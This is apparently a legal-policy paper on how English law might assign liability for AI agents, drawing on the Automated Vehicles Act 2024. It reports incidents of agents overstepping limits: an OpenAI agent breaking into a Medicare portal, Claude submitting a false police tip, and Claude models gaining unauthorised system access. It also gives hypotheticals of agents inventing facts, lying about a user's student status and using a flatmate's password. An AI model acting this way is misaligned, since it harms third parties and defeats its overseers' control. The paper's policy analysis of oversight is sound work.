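If an employee had invented the service record, the injured brother might not need to show that the employer was careless, because employers are liable for wrongs their staff commit at work. Anyone who thinks of users as principals would naturally want to extend this rule, called vicarious liability, to AI agents, but the taskforce rejected the idea. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) explains that an AI system cannot owe a duty, so it commits no wrong for which somebody else could be liable. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that a person's negligent misuse of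 AI can still make an employer vicariously liable. A private user is therefore liable in negligence only for her own carelessness, which is a much weaker form of responsibility than she has in contract.

The taskforce's statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, doesn't bind any court and covers only harm that nobody intended, but it is the nearest thing England has to an agreed account of the law. Its examples of carelessness include choosing, checking and supervising AI tools badly. These seem to concern professionals, so applying them to ordinary users takes some guesswork.

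*Wells v Cooper* (1958) suggests how a court might set the standard of care. A householder had fitted a door handle that came off in a visitor's hand, and the visitor fell. The Court of Appeal expected the householder to work as well as a reasonably competent carpenter doing a small job at home, but not as well as a professional working for pay, and found him not liable. A user of an AI agent might similarly have to show ordinary competence, but not the knowledge of a software engineer.

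Users are unlikely to fall short of that standard when they choose an agent. A user has probably been careful enough if she picks a well-known product for a job its developer sells it for, but probably not if she puts an experimental coding agent in charge of her father's medicine orders.

Users are more likely to be at fault for their instructions, as with the bicycle seller who told his agent nothing about the brakes. He might argue that he could not foresee an invented service record, but foreseeability is easy to establish. The Law Commission imagines a household robot that injures an infant while cleaning, after an enormous number of tests without such an accident. A court could still find the harm foreseeable, because even a small risk can count and nobody need predict exactly how the accident will happen. The robot's makers would not be liable in negligence if they had taken all reasonable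 precautions. AI systems are well known to make things up, so the dispute over the bicycle would be about what the seller should have done to guard against it.

The seller could have read the messages before handing over the bicycle. The Law Commission contrasts lawyers who cited cases invented by AI, which they could easily have checked, with a doctor who must decide whether to overrule a diagnostic system that may be better than she is. The seller is closer to the lawyers, because the conversation was short and he knew the truth. A man whose agent is disputing his gas bill may be closer to the doctor, because he could read every message and still miss a wrong figure.

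The duty to supervise must have limits, or nobody could leave an agent unattended without being negligent. The Act requires a public authority to approve a self-driving feature, but none has approved the seller's agent, so a court would have to decide how long the seller could reasonably leave it alone.

Users also can't look inside an agent or retrain it the way an employer can train staff. The Law Commission accepts that they may reasonably be unaware of a system's limitations, and suggests that distributors or developers should perhaps have a duty to explain them. Developers also keep changing their products after sale. A&O Shearman reports that the taskforce found software updates could help show that an application's developer had assumed a duty of care. In that respect, the developer looks more like an employer than the user does.

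The taskforce's general conclusion supports developers' liability as much as users'. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce as considering it highly likely that "a developer and/or deployer" would be liable for harm from an AI system acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Much depends on how autonomous the system is and how closely someone supervised it or should have done. Pinsent Masons takes this to mean that a developer's risk of liability grows with the system's autonomy, which is close to what Interface wanted. It isn't obvious, though, that a consumer who asks an app to sell a bicycle counts as a "deployer".

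If the user is the one harmed, her own carelessness can reduce the damages she recovers from the developer, but it can never defeat her claim entirely. The taskforce gives the examples of ignoring an AI system's warnings and failing to step in when errors first appear. It thinks this partial defence is most likely to apply to people using AI commercially.

### Consumers and businesses

Official guidance already applies this principle to businesses. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says that firms are responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. A firm that breaks consumer protection law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and have to compensate its customers.

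The guidance weakens the argument that people should answer only for technology they can inspect, since many small firms understand their software no better than their customers do. But under the guidance, a firm should test the agent before using it, have someone suitably experienced review its work regularly, and correct it quickly when it goes wrong. A firm can also raise these points with a supplier before it buys. A person who has downloaded an app to book a holiday has no staff to review its work and nobody to negotiate with.

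Businesses have further duties that consumers mostly lack. Some organisations owe non-delegable duties, which Mishcon de Reya notes can make them liable even if they were not negligent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*, on the draft of January 2026, reports that contracts often decide who bears a loss from AI. That suits two companies with lawyers better than a consumer given standard terms.

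Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that tort law needs only targeted changes to deal with agents, but that it must take into account how much control people have. A driver who chooses an autonomous vehicle has some control, while a hospital patient may not know that AI is involved. The holidaymaker has more control than a stranger her agent harms, but less than a company that can test the agent and limit what it does.

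Someone who wants to keep users responsible could make consumers and businesses equally answerable to the people they deal with, but treat them differently when deciding who finally pays. A hotel needs to know that a booking is firm, whether it comes from a family or a travel company. If the agent ignored a clear instruction, though, the family has a better claim than the company to get its money back from the developer.

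Existing consumer law would limit the user's losses in some cases. Someone whose agent orders the wrong toaster online can usually return it within 14 days under the Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013, without giving a reason. That right does not cover a hotel room for particular dates, so the traveller with 14 nights would have to rely on the hotel's goodwill or claim against the developer, whose terms may well exclude such claims. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, an unfair term does not bind her, but she might have to go to court to prove that it was unfair, and few people would do that over a hotel bill.

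## The view that unattended agents need a licensed operator

The third view holds that an agent that works while its user is asleep should have a licensed operator. It borrows the Act's rule that a licensed operator must oversee any journey on which nobody in the vehicle could take over. Making the user or the developer pay for a mistaken hotel booking determines who bears the loss, but it doesn't provide anyone to cancel the booking at three in the morning.

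### Why private owners lost the job of oversight

In their second consultation paper, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission initially proposed licensing only the companies that ran driverless passenger services and treating private vehicles much more lightly. A private vehicle's registered keeper, usually the owner, would have insured it, maintained it and overseen its journeys. Ministers would have had a reserve power to make keepers pass these duties to a licensed provider.

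Respondents disliked this, partly because the line between a private vehicle and a passenger service was hard to draw when people could lease a car briefly or lend it out through an online platform. They also doubted that private owners had the expertise to oversee a journey, install software and protect the car from hackers, which they saw as work for skilled professionals.

The third consultation paper proposed a licensed operator for every vehicle that travels with neither a driver nor a user-in-charge, whether it is a taxi, a lorry, a family car or a snow plough. Of the 74 people and organisations who answered the question, 58 agreed, four disagreed and 12 answered "other". Some supporters wanted only a temporary rule. The insurer Aviva expected it to need review once private citizens could use the technology safely, and Burges Salmon welcomed it for the early stage of deployment. The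 commissions thought it necessary "at least initially".

They also considered who the owners would be. Most people who keep a car today can drive it, but a car that never needs a driver will appeal to people who can't drive, perhaps because of age or a disability. These owners may struggle to take on technical duties. Agents will probably attract similar users. A woman who hands over a dispute about her gas bill because she doesn't understand the tariff is not well placed to check whether the agent has interpreted it correctly.

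### Four models of operation

The commissions described four ways of running vehicles without a user-in-charge, which can overlap.

In the simplest model, one company is both the authorised self-driving entity and the operator. The commissions expected this to be common at first, especially for passenger services, where the risks are high. If something goes wrong, there is no second company to blame, and the regulator doesn't have to work out which role the company failed in. In the United States, the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, proposed a single "Automated Driving Provider" to do everything. The British commissions allowed a combined company but would not require one, because they thought a requirement would effectively give a few large developers a monopoly.

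The operator can also be a separate business. A logistics firm might buy small, slow delivery pods that use paths shared with pedestrians, and oversee them itself. The company that sought authorisation for the pods would have to specify how to oversee and maintain them safely, and the logistics firm would have to show how it would follow those instructions. Separating the roles allows more competition but can leave gaps in responsibility. If a pod malfunctions after a software update, the developer may blame the way the update was installed, and the operator may blame the update itself.

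In another model, an operator sells its services to people who own their vehicles. The operator's licence would set out which duties it takes on and which remain with the owner. Respondents worried that owners would have to buy maintenance and insurance through the operator at unnecessary cost. Mobileye, which develops self-driving technology, wanted owning such a car to feel much like owning any other. The commissions thought the operator might at first need to install updates and carry out maintenance checks as well as oversee journeys, but they allowed for this to change with experience.

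The last model covers a feature that works only in a particular place, such as a public car park where cars park themselves. Children and pets get out of vehicles there, so somebody must be able to identify an unusual object or deal with a collision. The operator would be responsible only for oversight, and the owner would still insure the car and keep it roadworthy. If the public had no access to the car park, the scheme wouldn't apply, and ordinary law on workplaces and premises would cover any accident.

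### Why the organisation holds the licence

Remote staff can cause an accident without steering the car. Suppose a car stops for an object in its lane and alerts a remote assistant. The assistant decides from the video that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to continue, but the bag contains concrete. The law could require better-qualified assistants or a better organisation around them.

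Germany's 2021 rules, as the commissions describe them, put great weight on the qualifications of an individual "technical supervisor". The supervisor must hold a driving licence for the type of vehicle, be a qualified engineer or certified technician in a field such as mechanical, electrical or aerospace engineering, and complete a course run by the manufacturer. France shared criminal responsibility between the companies and an individual "authorised person", who needs the appropriate driving licence. A bill in Israel focused on how the control centre was run, but also provided for rules on staff training and criminal record checks.

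The British commissions preferred to regulate the organisation because they thought safety might depend less on an assistant's skill than on the money spent on reliable connections and suitable screens. They drew on work by human factors specialists for the United Nations, which described problems that an engineering degree would not fix. Remote operators reported boredom, inattention and motion sickness. Flat screens make distances hard to judge and can weaken a person's sense of urgency and empathy.

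They also declined to recommend a new criminal offence for individual assistants, because companies could use it to blame overworked or badly equipped staff and distract from their own failings. Anyone who drives a vehicle remotely would still face a driver's criminal liabilities. For other staff, the company's safety management system would have to include a way to raise safety concerns with senior managers.

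The case for licensing the organisation seems even stronger for AI agents. Germany could require a driving licence and an engineering qualification because both already existed. No comparable qualification shows that someone can oversee an agent that sells a bicycle and then disputes a gas bill. A regulator could still ask a company how many agents each person looks after, how quickly staff answer an alert, and how it oversees agents at night.

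### An agent that works overnight

Nobody is in charge of the bicycle agent while its owner sleeps, by the definition in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Even if he were awake in another room, a phone alert would be a poor substitute for warnings at the controls. The agent is on the equivalent of a no-user-in-charge journey, so it would need an operator.

Under section 12 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a whole journey counts as a no-user-in-charge journey if the relevant feature is engaged "at any point". Applied literally to agents, this rule would treat a whole task as unattended even if the user watched her agent compare train fares for half an hour and left it running only while she made tea. A law on agents would need a threshold to exclude such cases, perhaps based on how long the agent may act without its user and whether it can spend money or write to other people.

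Several writers have suggested some official or independent check on agents. In April 2025, Interface proposed that policymakers create registries or approval processes for highly autonomous agents, and asked whether agents it classes as level 5, or fully autonomous, should need authorisation for high-risk or open-ended uses. Feng, McDonald and Zhang proposed their autonomy certificates the same year. *Embodied AI* called for a counterpart to the authorised self-driving entity, and *How to Count AIs* proposed in 2026 that agents be run through limited-liability companies.

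None of these is a licence to look after agents while they run. Approval and certification assess an agent before people use it, and a company structure identifies someone to sue. An operator would deal with the conversation about the brakes while the buyer was still deciding whether to collect the bicycle. The case for licensing operators of consumer agents is therefore an inference from the Act and the reasoning behind it.

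The combined model fits best if the agent runs on its developer's servers, because the developer already holds the records and can switch the agent off. A bank or a consumer organisation could instead offer agents built on somebody else's AI model and hold the operator's licence itself. The marketplace site where the man sells his bicycle resembles the public car park, since it could oversee every agent trading there without taking responsibility for what those agents do elsewhere. An agent that only sorts its user's holiday photographs is more like a car in a private yard and probably needs no operator.

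### What the operator would need

An operator would need a log of what the user asked for, what the agent did and what it told other people, kept where the agent could not alter it. Interface already recommends logging agents' decisions and labelling their actions as coming from an AI. An operator would also have to examine the log while the task was still under way.

This is harder with agents than with cars. In the standard account of remote assistance, a vehicle that meets a situation it can't manage stops and asks for help. Remote staff can look after many vehicles because they wait for these requests. The bicycle agent didn't recognise that it had a problem. It lacked a fact about the brakes, made one up and carried on, so an operator waiting for a request would not have received one. An operator of agents would probably spend most of its effort detecting problems. It might use separate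 software to compare each message with what the user had said, and hold back any factual claim that the software could not trace to him.

Logs also contain private material. Staff overseeing a driverless taxi see a street and perhaps a passenger, but staff overseeing a household's agents might see medical letters, bank statements and family quarrels. Automated checks could limit how much staff read by passing on only the doubtful part of a conversation. A user might reasonably accept this for a bicycle sale but not for messages to her doctor.

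The operator would need to be able to stop the agent and deal with any problems that stopping it causes. A car that stops across a junction can become a hazard, so the commissions wanted operators to plan for removing vehicles that cause an obstruction. If an agent stops halfway through a sale, the buyer may have already paid and be on the way. The operator would need permission to contact the buyer, cancel the sale within agreed limits and wake the owner.

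The operator would also need enough staff for its busiest hour. The commissions wanted operators of driverless vehicles to staff for peak demand, not average demand, because even if the vehicles run for long periods without human help, as hoped, many may need it at once. They cited the flash floods, petrol queues and motorway protests that had occurred while they were writing. Agents could produce sharper peaks. An airline might cancel 200 flights at midnight, sending thousands of agents to rebook them, or one bad software update might give every agent the same fault. Staff need rest too. British air traffic controllers must have a half-hour break during or after every two-hour period, and an operator with one person on nights could not offer that.

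Finally, the operator would have to report what went wrong to a regulator and to anyone the agent had affected. The Act makes it a crime for a company to hide safety information from the regulator. But a company can't report a problem it hasn't noticed, and two incidents in 2026 showed that noticing can take a long time.

### The Medicare breach and the false police tip

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending tried and failed to obtain non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what followed, using emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing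 billions of past runs, and told the government agency in charge of Medicare on 10 September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information.

The other incident began on 18 July, during an automated test in which Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

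Nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip until the company found it in its test logs on 28 September, as Novaknown reported in *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police did not know either until Anthropic contacted them on 7 October. They found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

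| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acted | 19 June | 18 July |
| Company had found it | By 12 August | 28 September |
| Company told the agency | 10 September | 7 October |
| Days from action to notice | 83 | 81 |

Neither incident arose from consumer use. The Medicare agent was an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and the false tip came from a test. A licence that covered only agents working for private users would not have applied to either. The incidents are still useful evidence about detection. Both companies had advantages that an operator would want, since they ran the agents themselves and had kept the records, but each took weeks to find out what had happened.

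A second set of incidents at Anthropic shows that searching old logs is unreliable as well as slow. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That scan missed some relevant transcripts, and the fourth case, from January, came to light only in August. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged by an initial scan, and found no other cases as serious.

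That result is encouraging about what automated review can do at scale, but the review came months after the event. Someone who has been lied to about a bicycle needs the lie found before he rides it down a hill. Consumer agents may be easier to oversee in one respect, because a user who wakes up to a strange sale will complain. But the person harmed by an agent may not know that anything is wrong. The Philadelphia police, for example, had the false tip in their records for 81 days without knowing it was there.

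Both companies told the agencies concerned about the incidents and published accounts of them. Besides the police tip, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers cases in which Claude exploited software flaws or got around restrictions on data, and it describes the real-world impact as minimal. But officials criticised the delays. Philadelphia's police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", and Australia's prime minister thought OpenAI had taken far too long, as Kobie reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026).

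OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach, a delay that better monitoring might have shortened. It then waited about four more weeks before telling Australia, which a legal deadline could have addressed. It sent the message to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. Information Age found that the prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent the message. A duty to report would work much better if the law also specified who should receive the report.

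Sometimes nobody can tell who operates an agent. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) describes an investigation by Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI. Transluce found agents using government websites in unintended ways, but could not clearly attribute some of the activity to OpenAI. A car has a number plate and an entry in a public register. A licensing scheme for agents would need an equivalent, so that a website's owner could find an agent's operator and ask them to stop.

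The Act's treatment of trials suggests that a scheme limited to consumer products would be too narrow. The commissions considered exempting trials from the offence of running a vehicle without a driver or a licensed operator, but decided against it. A developer that wanted to trial an empty vehicle on a public road could use a remote driver, who would watch it at all times. Testing an agent on real websites is a similar experiment in a public place. Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour.

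### Cost and competition

The cost of round-the-clock oversight would depend mainly on how often a human had to look. As a made-up example, if a reviewer costs £30 an hour and can deal with ten alerts in that time, each alert costs £3. If one task in 300 raises an alert, oversight adds a penny to the average task. If one in ten does, it adds 30p, which hardly matters when selling a second-hand bicycle for £170 but would probably put people off using an agent to reorder milk. Spare staff for busy periods would add more.

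An operator could cut this cost by making its alerts less sensitive, and users would be unlikely to notice. This is a good reason to require a licence instead of relying on a voluntary promise. The commissions wanted the regulator to be able to enter a remote centre and check that it worked as the operator had claimed. They also wanted each operator's duties to vary with the type of service. A regulator of agents could likewise set light duties for shopping under £50 and heavier ones for selling a car or moving savings.

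The threat to competition is more serious. A night shift would cost a firm with 3,000 customers far more per customer than it would cost a company with millions. Large developers might even welcome a licence that kept small rivals out. The British Insurance Brokers' Association had a related worry that a few big leasing companies might dominate the market for driverless cars and arrange their insurance too.

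The commissions' answer was to let independent operators compete. The transport company FirstGroup liked the flexibility, and the accountancy firm KPMG expected it to attract new firms and private capital. Five small agent companies could likewise pay one operator to oversee their agents at night. This would work only if the operator could read the logs, stop the agents and get clear instructions for running them safely. Under the commissions' scheme, a developer that supplies vehicles to other operators has to provide such instructions, and the authority approves them. Without a similar rule for agents, a large developer could refuse outside operators access to its products.

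Separate companies could also blame each other. If an agent ignored an order to stop, the operator might say the developer's control had failed, while the developer might say the operator had used it wrongly. Licensing one company to do both jobs would avoid that dispute but leave less choice. For agents that can do serious harm, starting with combined companies seems safer, as it was for driverless taxis.

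### Suppliers abroad

A driverless taxi has to be on a British road, where the police can stop it, but a British user's agent may run on servers abroad, controlled by a company with no British office.

The commissions saw a similar problem with remote operation centres and recommended that operators run them in Great Britain. They thought it would be extremely difficult to hold an operator with an overseas centre to account, since the regulator might need to inspect the premises or prosecute the company. Parliament did not include this requirement among the objectives in section 12, though ministers may still be able to impose it in the licensing regulations.

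The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* has some reach abroad. The regulator can have a company's workers questioned even if their job is their only connection with the United Kingdom, and the interview can take place online. It can also share information with similar authorities overseas. These powers work because the company wants to keep its licence, so they would do little against a developer that never applied for one.

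Requiring a British centre would be a heavier burden for agents than for cars, because a taxi company needs people and premises here anyway. A developer might withdraw from Britain to avoid the expense. A lighter rule could require a British company that answers to the regulator and can stop the agents, but let the staff work anywhere. The regulator would have to make sure that this company had real control. In British lorry and bus licensing, "fronting" is when an unlicensed business operates behind somebody else's licence, and the people involved can lose their good repute.

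A national licence would also fail to protect a country's residents from agents used abroad. Australia could license every agent that Australians use and still have no control over an agent that breaks into an Australian portal while working for someone in California. Protecting strangers depends more on the country that licenses the operator than on the country where the harm happens, so regulators would need to cooperate.

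### Agents on a user's own computer

The scheme is weakest when an agent runs on a user's own computer. If someone downloads a model, connects it to their email and leaves it running on a laptop overnight, there may be no company that holds a log or can stop it.

Under the private-owner model, an owner who runs an agent at home could subscribe to an operator, which would receive a copy of the log and install a remote stop. But people often run software at home to keep their data away from companies, which they couldn't do if an operator received every message. The owner could also remove the remote stop.

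The commissions' main reason for requiring an operator also applies less well to someone who sets up her own agent. They were worried about owners without technical skill, and she probably has more of it than most users. But even a software engineer is no more able than the bicycle seller to notice a false message while asleep.

An offence like the one for sending out an empty car without an operator would be very hard to enforce against agents run at home, because outsiders can't see them running. Controls would be easier to apply where an agent has to deal with a regulated business. If they could tell that they were dealing with an agent, a bank could refuse its payment when it had no registered operator, and a marketplace could close its account. Ordinary email has no such control, and an agent can make a false claim about a bicycle's brakes by email as easily as through a marketplace.

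## Whether an agent's work can be divided as driving is

All three views assume that someone can distinguish the user's part of a finished task from the machine's. This is usually possible with a car, because the user decides where to go and the car handles the steering, braking and signalling. But the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission had difficulty with the choice of route, because it is partly about where to go and partly about how to drive there.

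### Choosing the road and choosing the lane

In a 2018 consultation, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission asked whether a user-in-charge should answer for offences that depend on where a vehicle goes. Opinions were mixed, and many respondents were unsure whether to blame the vehicle or the user for a bad route. The commissions' background papers for the consultation called decisions about where to drive "strategic driving" and gave the examples of driving on moorland, a footpath or a cycle track. SAE International, the engineering body, treats route planning as the user's job, even if navigation software does some of it.

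By 2022 the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission had decided to split route planning in two. The vehicle handles tactical route planning, such as picking a lane, so the user isn't responsible if the car strays into a bus lane. The user is largely responsible for strategic route planning, which means choosing the roads. She has to pay the tolls, and she is responsible for sending a vehicle where its type or load is banned, such as taking dangerous goods through certain tunnels. An international standard for low-speed automated driving makes a similar division. It fixes a route's length and curvature in advance but not its width, so the route determines the road but not the vehicle's position on it.

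The user is responsible for almost all strategic planning, but the commissions expected the vehicle to keep out of places where driving is clearly illegal. Their examples were a verge, a closed road and the wrong end of a one-way street. Choosing a road is a strategic decision, so turning into a closed one would otherwise count as the user's mistake. Assigning it to the vehicle makes sense, though, because the vehicle should be detecting road signs while the user does something else. The commissions seem to have considered who could notice the problem as well as what kind of decision it was.

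Parliament put only part of this into the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Section 48 makes the user responsible for tolls and charges, but it doesn't mention banned loads or tunnels. Ministers could clarify whether taking a banned load through a tunnel arises from "the way in which a vehicle is driven", and if they don't, a court may have to.

### Sorting 71 offences

The wider distinction is between dynamic driving, such as steering, braking and watching the road, and everything else, such as insuring the car. This is easy to explain, but it was much harder to apply when the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission tried it on 71 existing offences. They sorted the offences into seven groups, covering the driver's condition, the vehicle's condition, how it is driven, where it is driven, where it is left, what happens after an accident, and safety, including children's.

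Only the group of rules on how a vehicle is driven fits neatly on the dynamic side, and some individual rules belong on both sides. The motorway regulations, for example, forbid drivers to stop on the hard shoulder without a good reason or to stay there longer than necessary. Of these two acts, only stopping is dynamic. If a self-driving car breaks down, the law can leave pulling over to the car, but it still has to make somebody responsible for getting the car moved.

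The wording of the offences made responsibility harder to divide. Some apply to a person "driving" a vehicle, others to one "using" it, "in charge of" it or "propelling" it. Only someone driving or propelling a vehicle can be guilty of going through a red light, but anyone "using" it may be guilty of going the wrong way down a one-way street. The commissions concluded that they couldn't redefine "driver" or "user" once for all purposes, and would have to look at the policy behind each offence.

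Compiling a list of driving offences was tedious but possible. The commissions could start from the magistrates' sentencing guidelines, which cover the most common road traffic offences, and they left out local bylaws and rules that apply only to farm or commercial vehicles. Nobody could compile a similar list for an agent that books flights, disputes a gas bill and writes to a landlord, because almost any area of law might apply to its work.

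### A flight for under £200

Suppose that on a Wednesday a traveller tells her agent to book "a flight to Lisbon next Friday, under £200", gives it her card and goes to bed. The cheapest fare is £230. The agent joins the airline's discount club, which takes £20 off the fare but costs £4 a month for at least a year. It then gets another £15 off by ticking a box to say that she is a student, although she left university nine years ago. She wakes up on Thursday to a £195 ticket for the next day, when she had meant the Friday of the following week.

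The false statement is the easiest of these to classify. The traveller wanted a cheap flight and never asked for a lie, so the lie was a means the agent chose. It resembles a car taking a short cut the wrong way down a one-way street, which is wrong whatever the destination. The Law Commission uses the term "reward hacking" for an AI system that pursues an outcome in a way its developers did not intend, and ticking the student box looks like a small case of it. The traveller would be responsible if she had told the agent to say whatever brought the price down, or if she had left "student" in her profile for nine years. The second case is a little like failing to keep a car roadworthy, since she is the one who knows that the entry is out of date.

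Responsibility for the subscription is harder to assign. Its nearest equivalent in driving is a toll, which the Act leaves the user responsible for paying. But a user-in-charge can check before she sets off whether her route enters London's congestion charge zone, whereas the traveller didn't know the club existed. It is also unclear whether the agent kept to her £200 limit. The ticket cost £195, and the first month's fee brought the total to £199. Over the year she will pay £243, £13 more than the ordinary fare. Most people who ask for a flight under £200 would probably want all £48 of the year's fees counted, but she didn't say so.

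If a user asks an agent on a Wednesday to book something for "next Friday" and it books the wrong Friday, the agent has misunderstood the goal. Had she typed the exact date and the agent booked another, the error would clearly be the agent's. But "next Friday" means different days to different people, so she contributed to the mistake, and so did the developer, whose agent guessed when it could have asked. Driving law doesn't help here, because driving well to the wrong town is not an offence, and the Law Commissions therefore had no reason to decide whose mistake that would be. For agents, a lawful result that the user didn't want may be the most common kind of failure.

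On the road, the line between strategic and tactical decisions comes from the road network, which is the same for every user. An agent's task has no such fixed structure, so the line moves with the user's instructions. In the flight booking, each step served a larger goal and was also a goal in itself: the agent joined the club to get a discount, and sought the discount to bring the price under £200. How many of these decisions the traveller made herself depends on how much she wrote. A user who adds "no subscriptions" has decided whether to join the club, while one who writes "as cheap as you can" has left that decision to the agent. If responsibility followed this line, the law would reward vague instructions, because users would be responsible for less the less they said.

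Sorting an agent's acts by their effects might work better. The law could require the user's own decision on any recurring charge, any statement of fact about her and any date she had not given exactly, however the agent came to need it. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission wanted something similar for driving, with a general principle and two lists that ministers could amend. This is feasible for flights, because a booking form has a limited number of fields, but it would not work for an agent told to "sort out my summer".

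### What an immunity would remove

Even if the line could be drawn, the traveller may not need the protection a user-in-charge gets, which is immunity from criminal offences and traffic penalties. Booking the wrong Friday and joining a discount club are not crimes. Getting a student fare by lying could be fraud, but fraud requires dishonesty, and she was asleep, so on these facts she has committed no offence that an immunity would excuse.

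Drivers are in a different position because many of their offences need no proof of a guilty mind. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission explained that "using" a vehicle in prohibited circumstances is an offence regardless of fault, whereas "causing or permitting" someone else to use it depends on what the defendant knew. Even a passenger can be "using" a vehicle. In *Cobb v Williams*, a friend was driving a man home in the man's own uninsured car, and the court held that the owner was using it because he was in it and the journey was for his own purposes. People who can be convicted without being at fault need a clear statement of when they are not liable.

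According to the Law Commission, most offences outside driving require a particular state of mind, which must be the person's and not the AI system's. Someone commits perjury, for example, only if they make a statement that they know to be false or do not believe to be true. A user who neither knew nor suspected what their agent was doing will therefore often have committed no offence, even without an immunity like the user-in-charge's.

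Unauthorised access to a computer is a good test, because agents work by operating other people's systems. Suppose the traveller's agent finds her flatmate's airline password saved on a shared laptop and logs in to spend his voucher. Under section 1 of the UK Parliament's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* (1990), a person is guilty only if she intends to secure access to a program or data and knows, when she causes the computer to act, that the access is unauthorised. The traveller had no such intent. She could be guilty if she had told the agent to get into somebody else's account, even without saying whose, because her intent need not target a particular computer.

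Suppose the agent wakes her to ask whether it may use the flatmate's login, and she taps "yes" although she knows he would object. She now has the knowledge that the offence requires. A request for approval can therefore make an otherwise innocent user guilty, which is awkward because many people want agents to ask for approval more often. That result seems right if the request is clear. It would be unfair if the agent had only asked whether to "apply the saved credentials", although she may then not have understood enough to know that anything was wrong.

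The traffic-infraction test in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* allows no proof of what anyone was thinking. It would therefore miss the bicycle agent's lie and unauthorised access, even an intrusion like the one into Australia's Medicare portal.

### When a user could still be guilty

Some computer offences can be committed recklessly. Section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer, even temporarily. The defendant must know that the act is unauthorised, but she need only be reckless about the impairment. Suppose a travel site's operator tells a traveller to stop sending automated requests, and she responds by having her agent check fares 50 times a second. If this severely slows the site, she might well be guilty, and the maximum sentence is ten years.

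She couldn't easily reply that the agent did it, since the section treats causing an act to be done as doing it. She might argue that the agent's behaviour was so unexpected that it broke the chain of causation, but not if she had asked for the requests herself. The Law Commission expects defendants to try this argument. In 2015 Parliament added a more serious offence, section 3ZA, for acts that cause or risk serious damage to things such as human welfare or the economy. It combines knowledge and recklessness in the same way, and the maximum sentence is 14 years in prison, or life in the worst cases.

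The same statute may also apply to developers, because section 3A makes it an offence to supply a program believing that it is likely to be used to commit one of these computer offences. This would cover someone who sells an agent for breaking into accounts. It doesn't seem to cover the developer of an ordinary travel-booking agent that occasionally breaks into an account by itself, because if no person has the required knowledge, nobody is using the program to commit an offence.

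Recklessness also matters for false statements. The Law Commission imagines a company whose AI system writes to investors unchecked and learns that false claims about the company's products bring in more money. Section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012 makes it an offence to mislead people into certain investments knowingly or recklessly. The company may not have known about any particular statement. It would be reckless only if it was aware of the risk of false statements and unreasonably took it, which may also be hard to prove. It's possible that nobody would be guilty, and the Law Commission leaves open whether that would be acceptable, since the law already leaves some harm unpunished.

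An immunity would widen that gap. A user who has no idea that her agent lies hardly needs the protection, but the immunity would also cover a user who caught her agent lying to a buyer last week and has since sent it out to sell something else.

An agent's mistake could make a blameless user a criminal in at least one case. A woman tells her agent to renew her car insurance, and it enters a start date one day too late. She drives to work on the uninsured day, believing that she is covered. Using a car without insurance is an offence that needs no guilty mind, so her belief is no defence. But the Automated Vehicles Act leaves the duty to insure with the person even when the car drives itself, and it would be odd to treat her more leniently because software filled in a form. A defence for people who had taken reasonable steps to check would be fairer than an immunity, and it could also cover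 someone whose broker made the mistake.

Other regulatory offences probably work in the same way, though somebody would have to check each one. On the evidence of these statutes, users of agents do not need a general criminal immunity. The rules on proof support this conclusion, because a user-in-charge who relies on her immunity must prove that she was the user-in-charge, while in a prosecution for unauthorised access the prosecution must prove what the user knew. Users could come to need immunity if Parliament created offences of "using" an agent in prohibited circumstances, since a court that followed *Cobb v Williams* might then convict people who were asleep while the agent worked for them.

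### What else the division rests on

Dividing driving between a person and a machine also requires a standard for judging the machine's share. For cars, that standard is the careful and competent driver, which draws on decades of driving tests and court cases. People apply even numerical rules with some leeway. Police guidelines from 2013, which the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission reproduced, suggest a fixed penalty in a 50 mph zone only from 57 mph, and distinguish a choice to offend from a genuine mistake. Similarly, someone asked to find a flight under £200 might ring to ask about one that costs £203 but is otherwise perfect.

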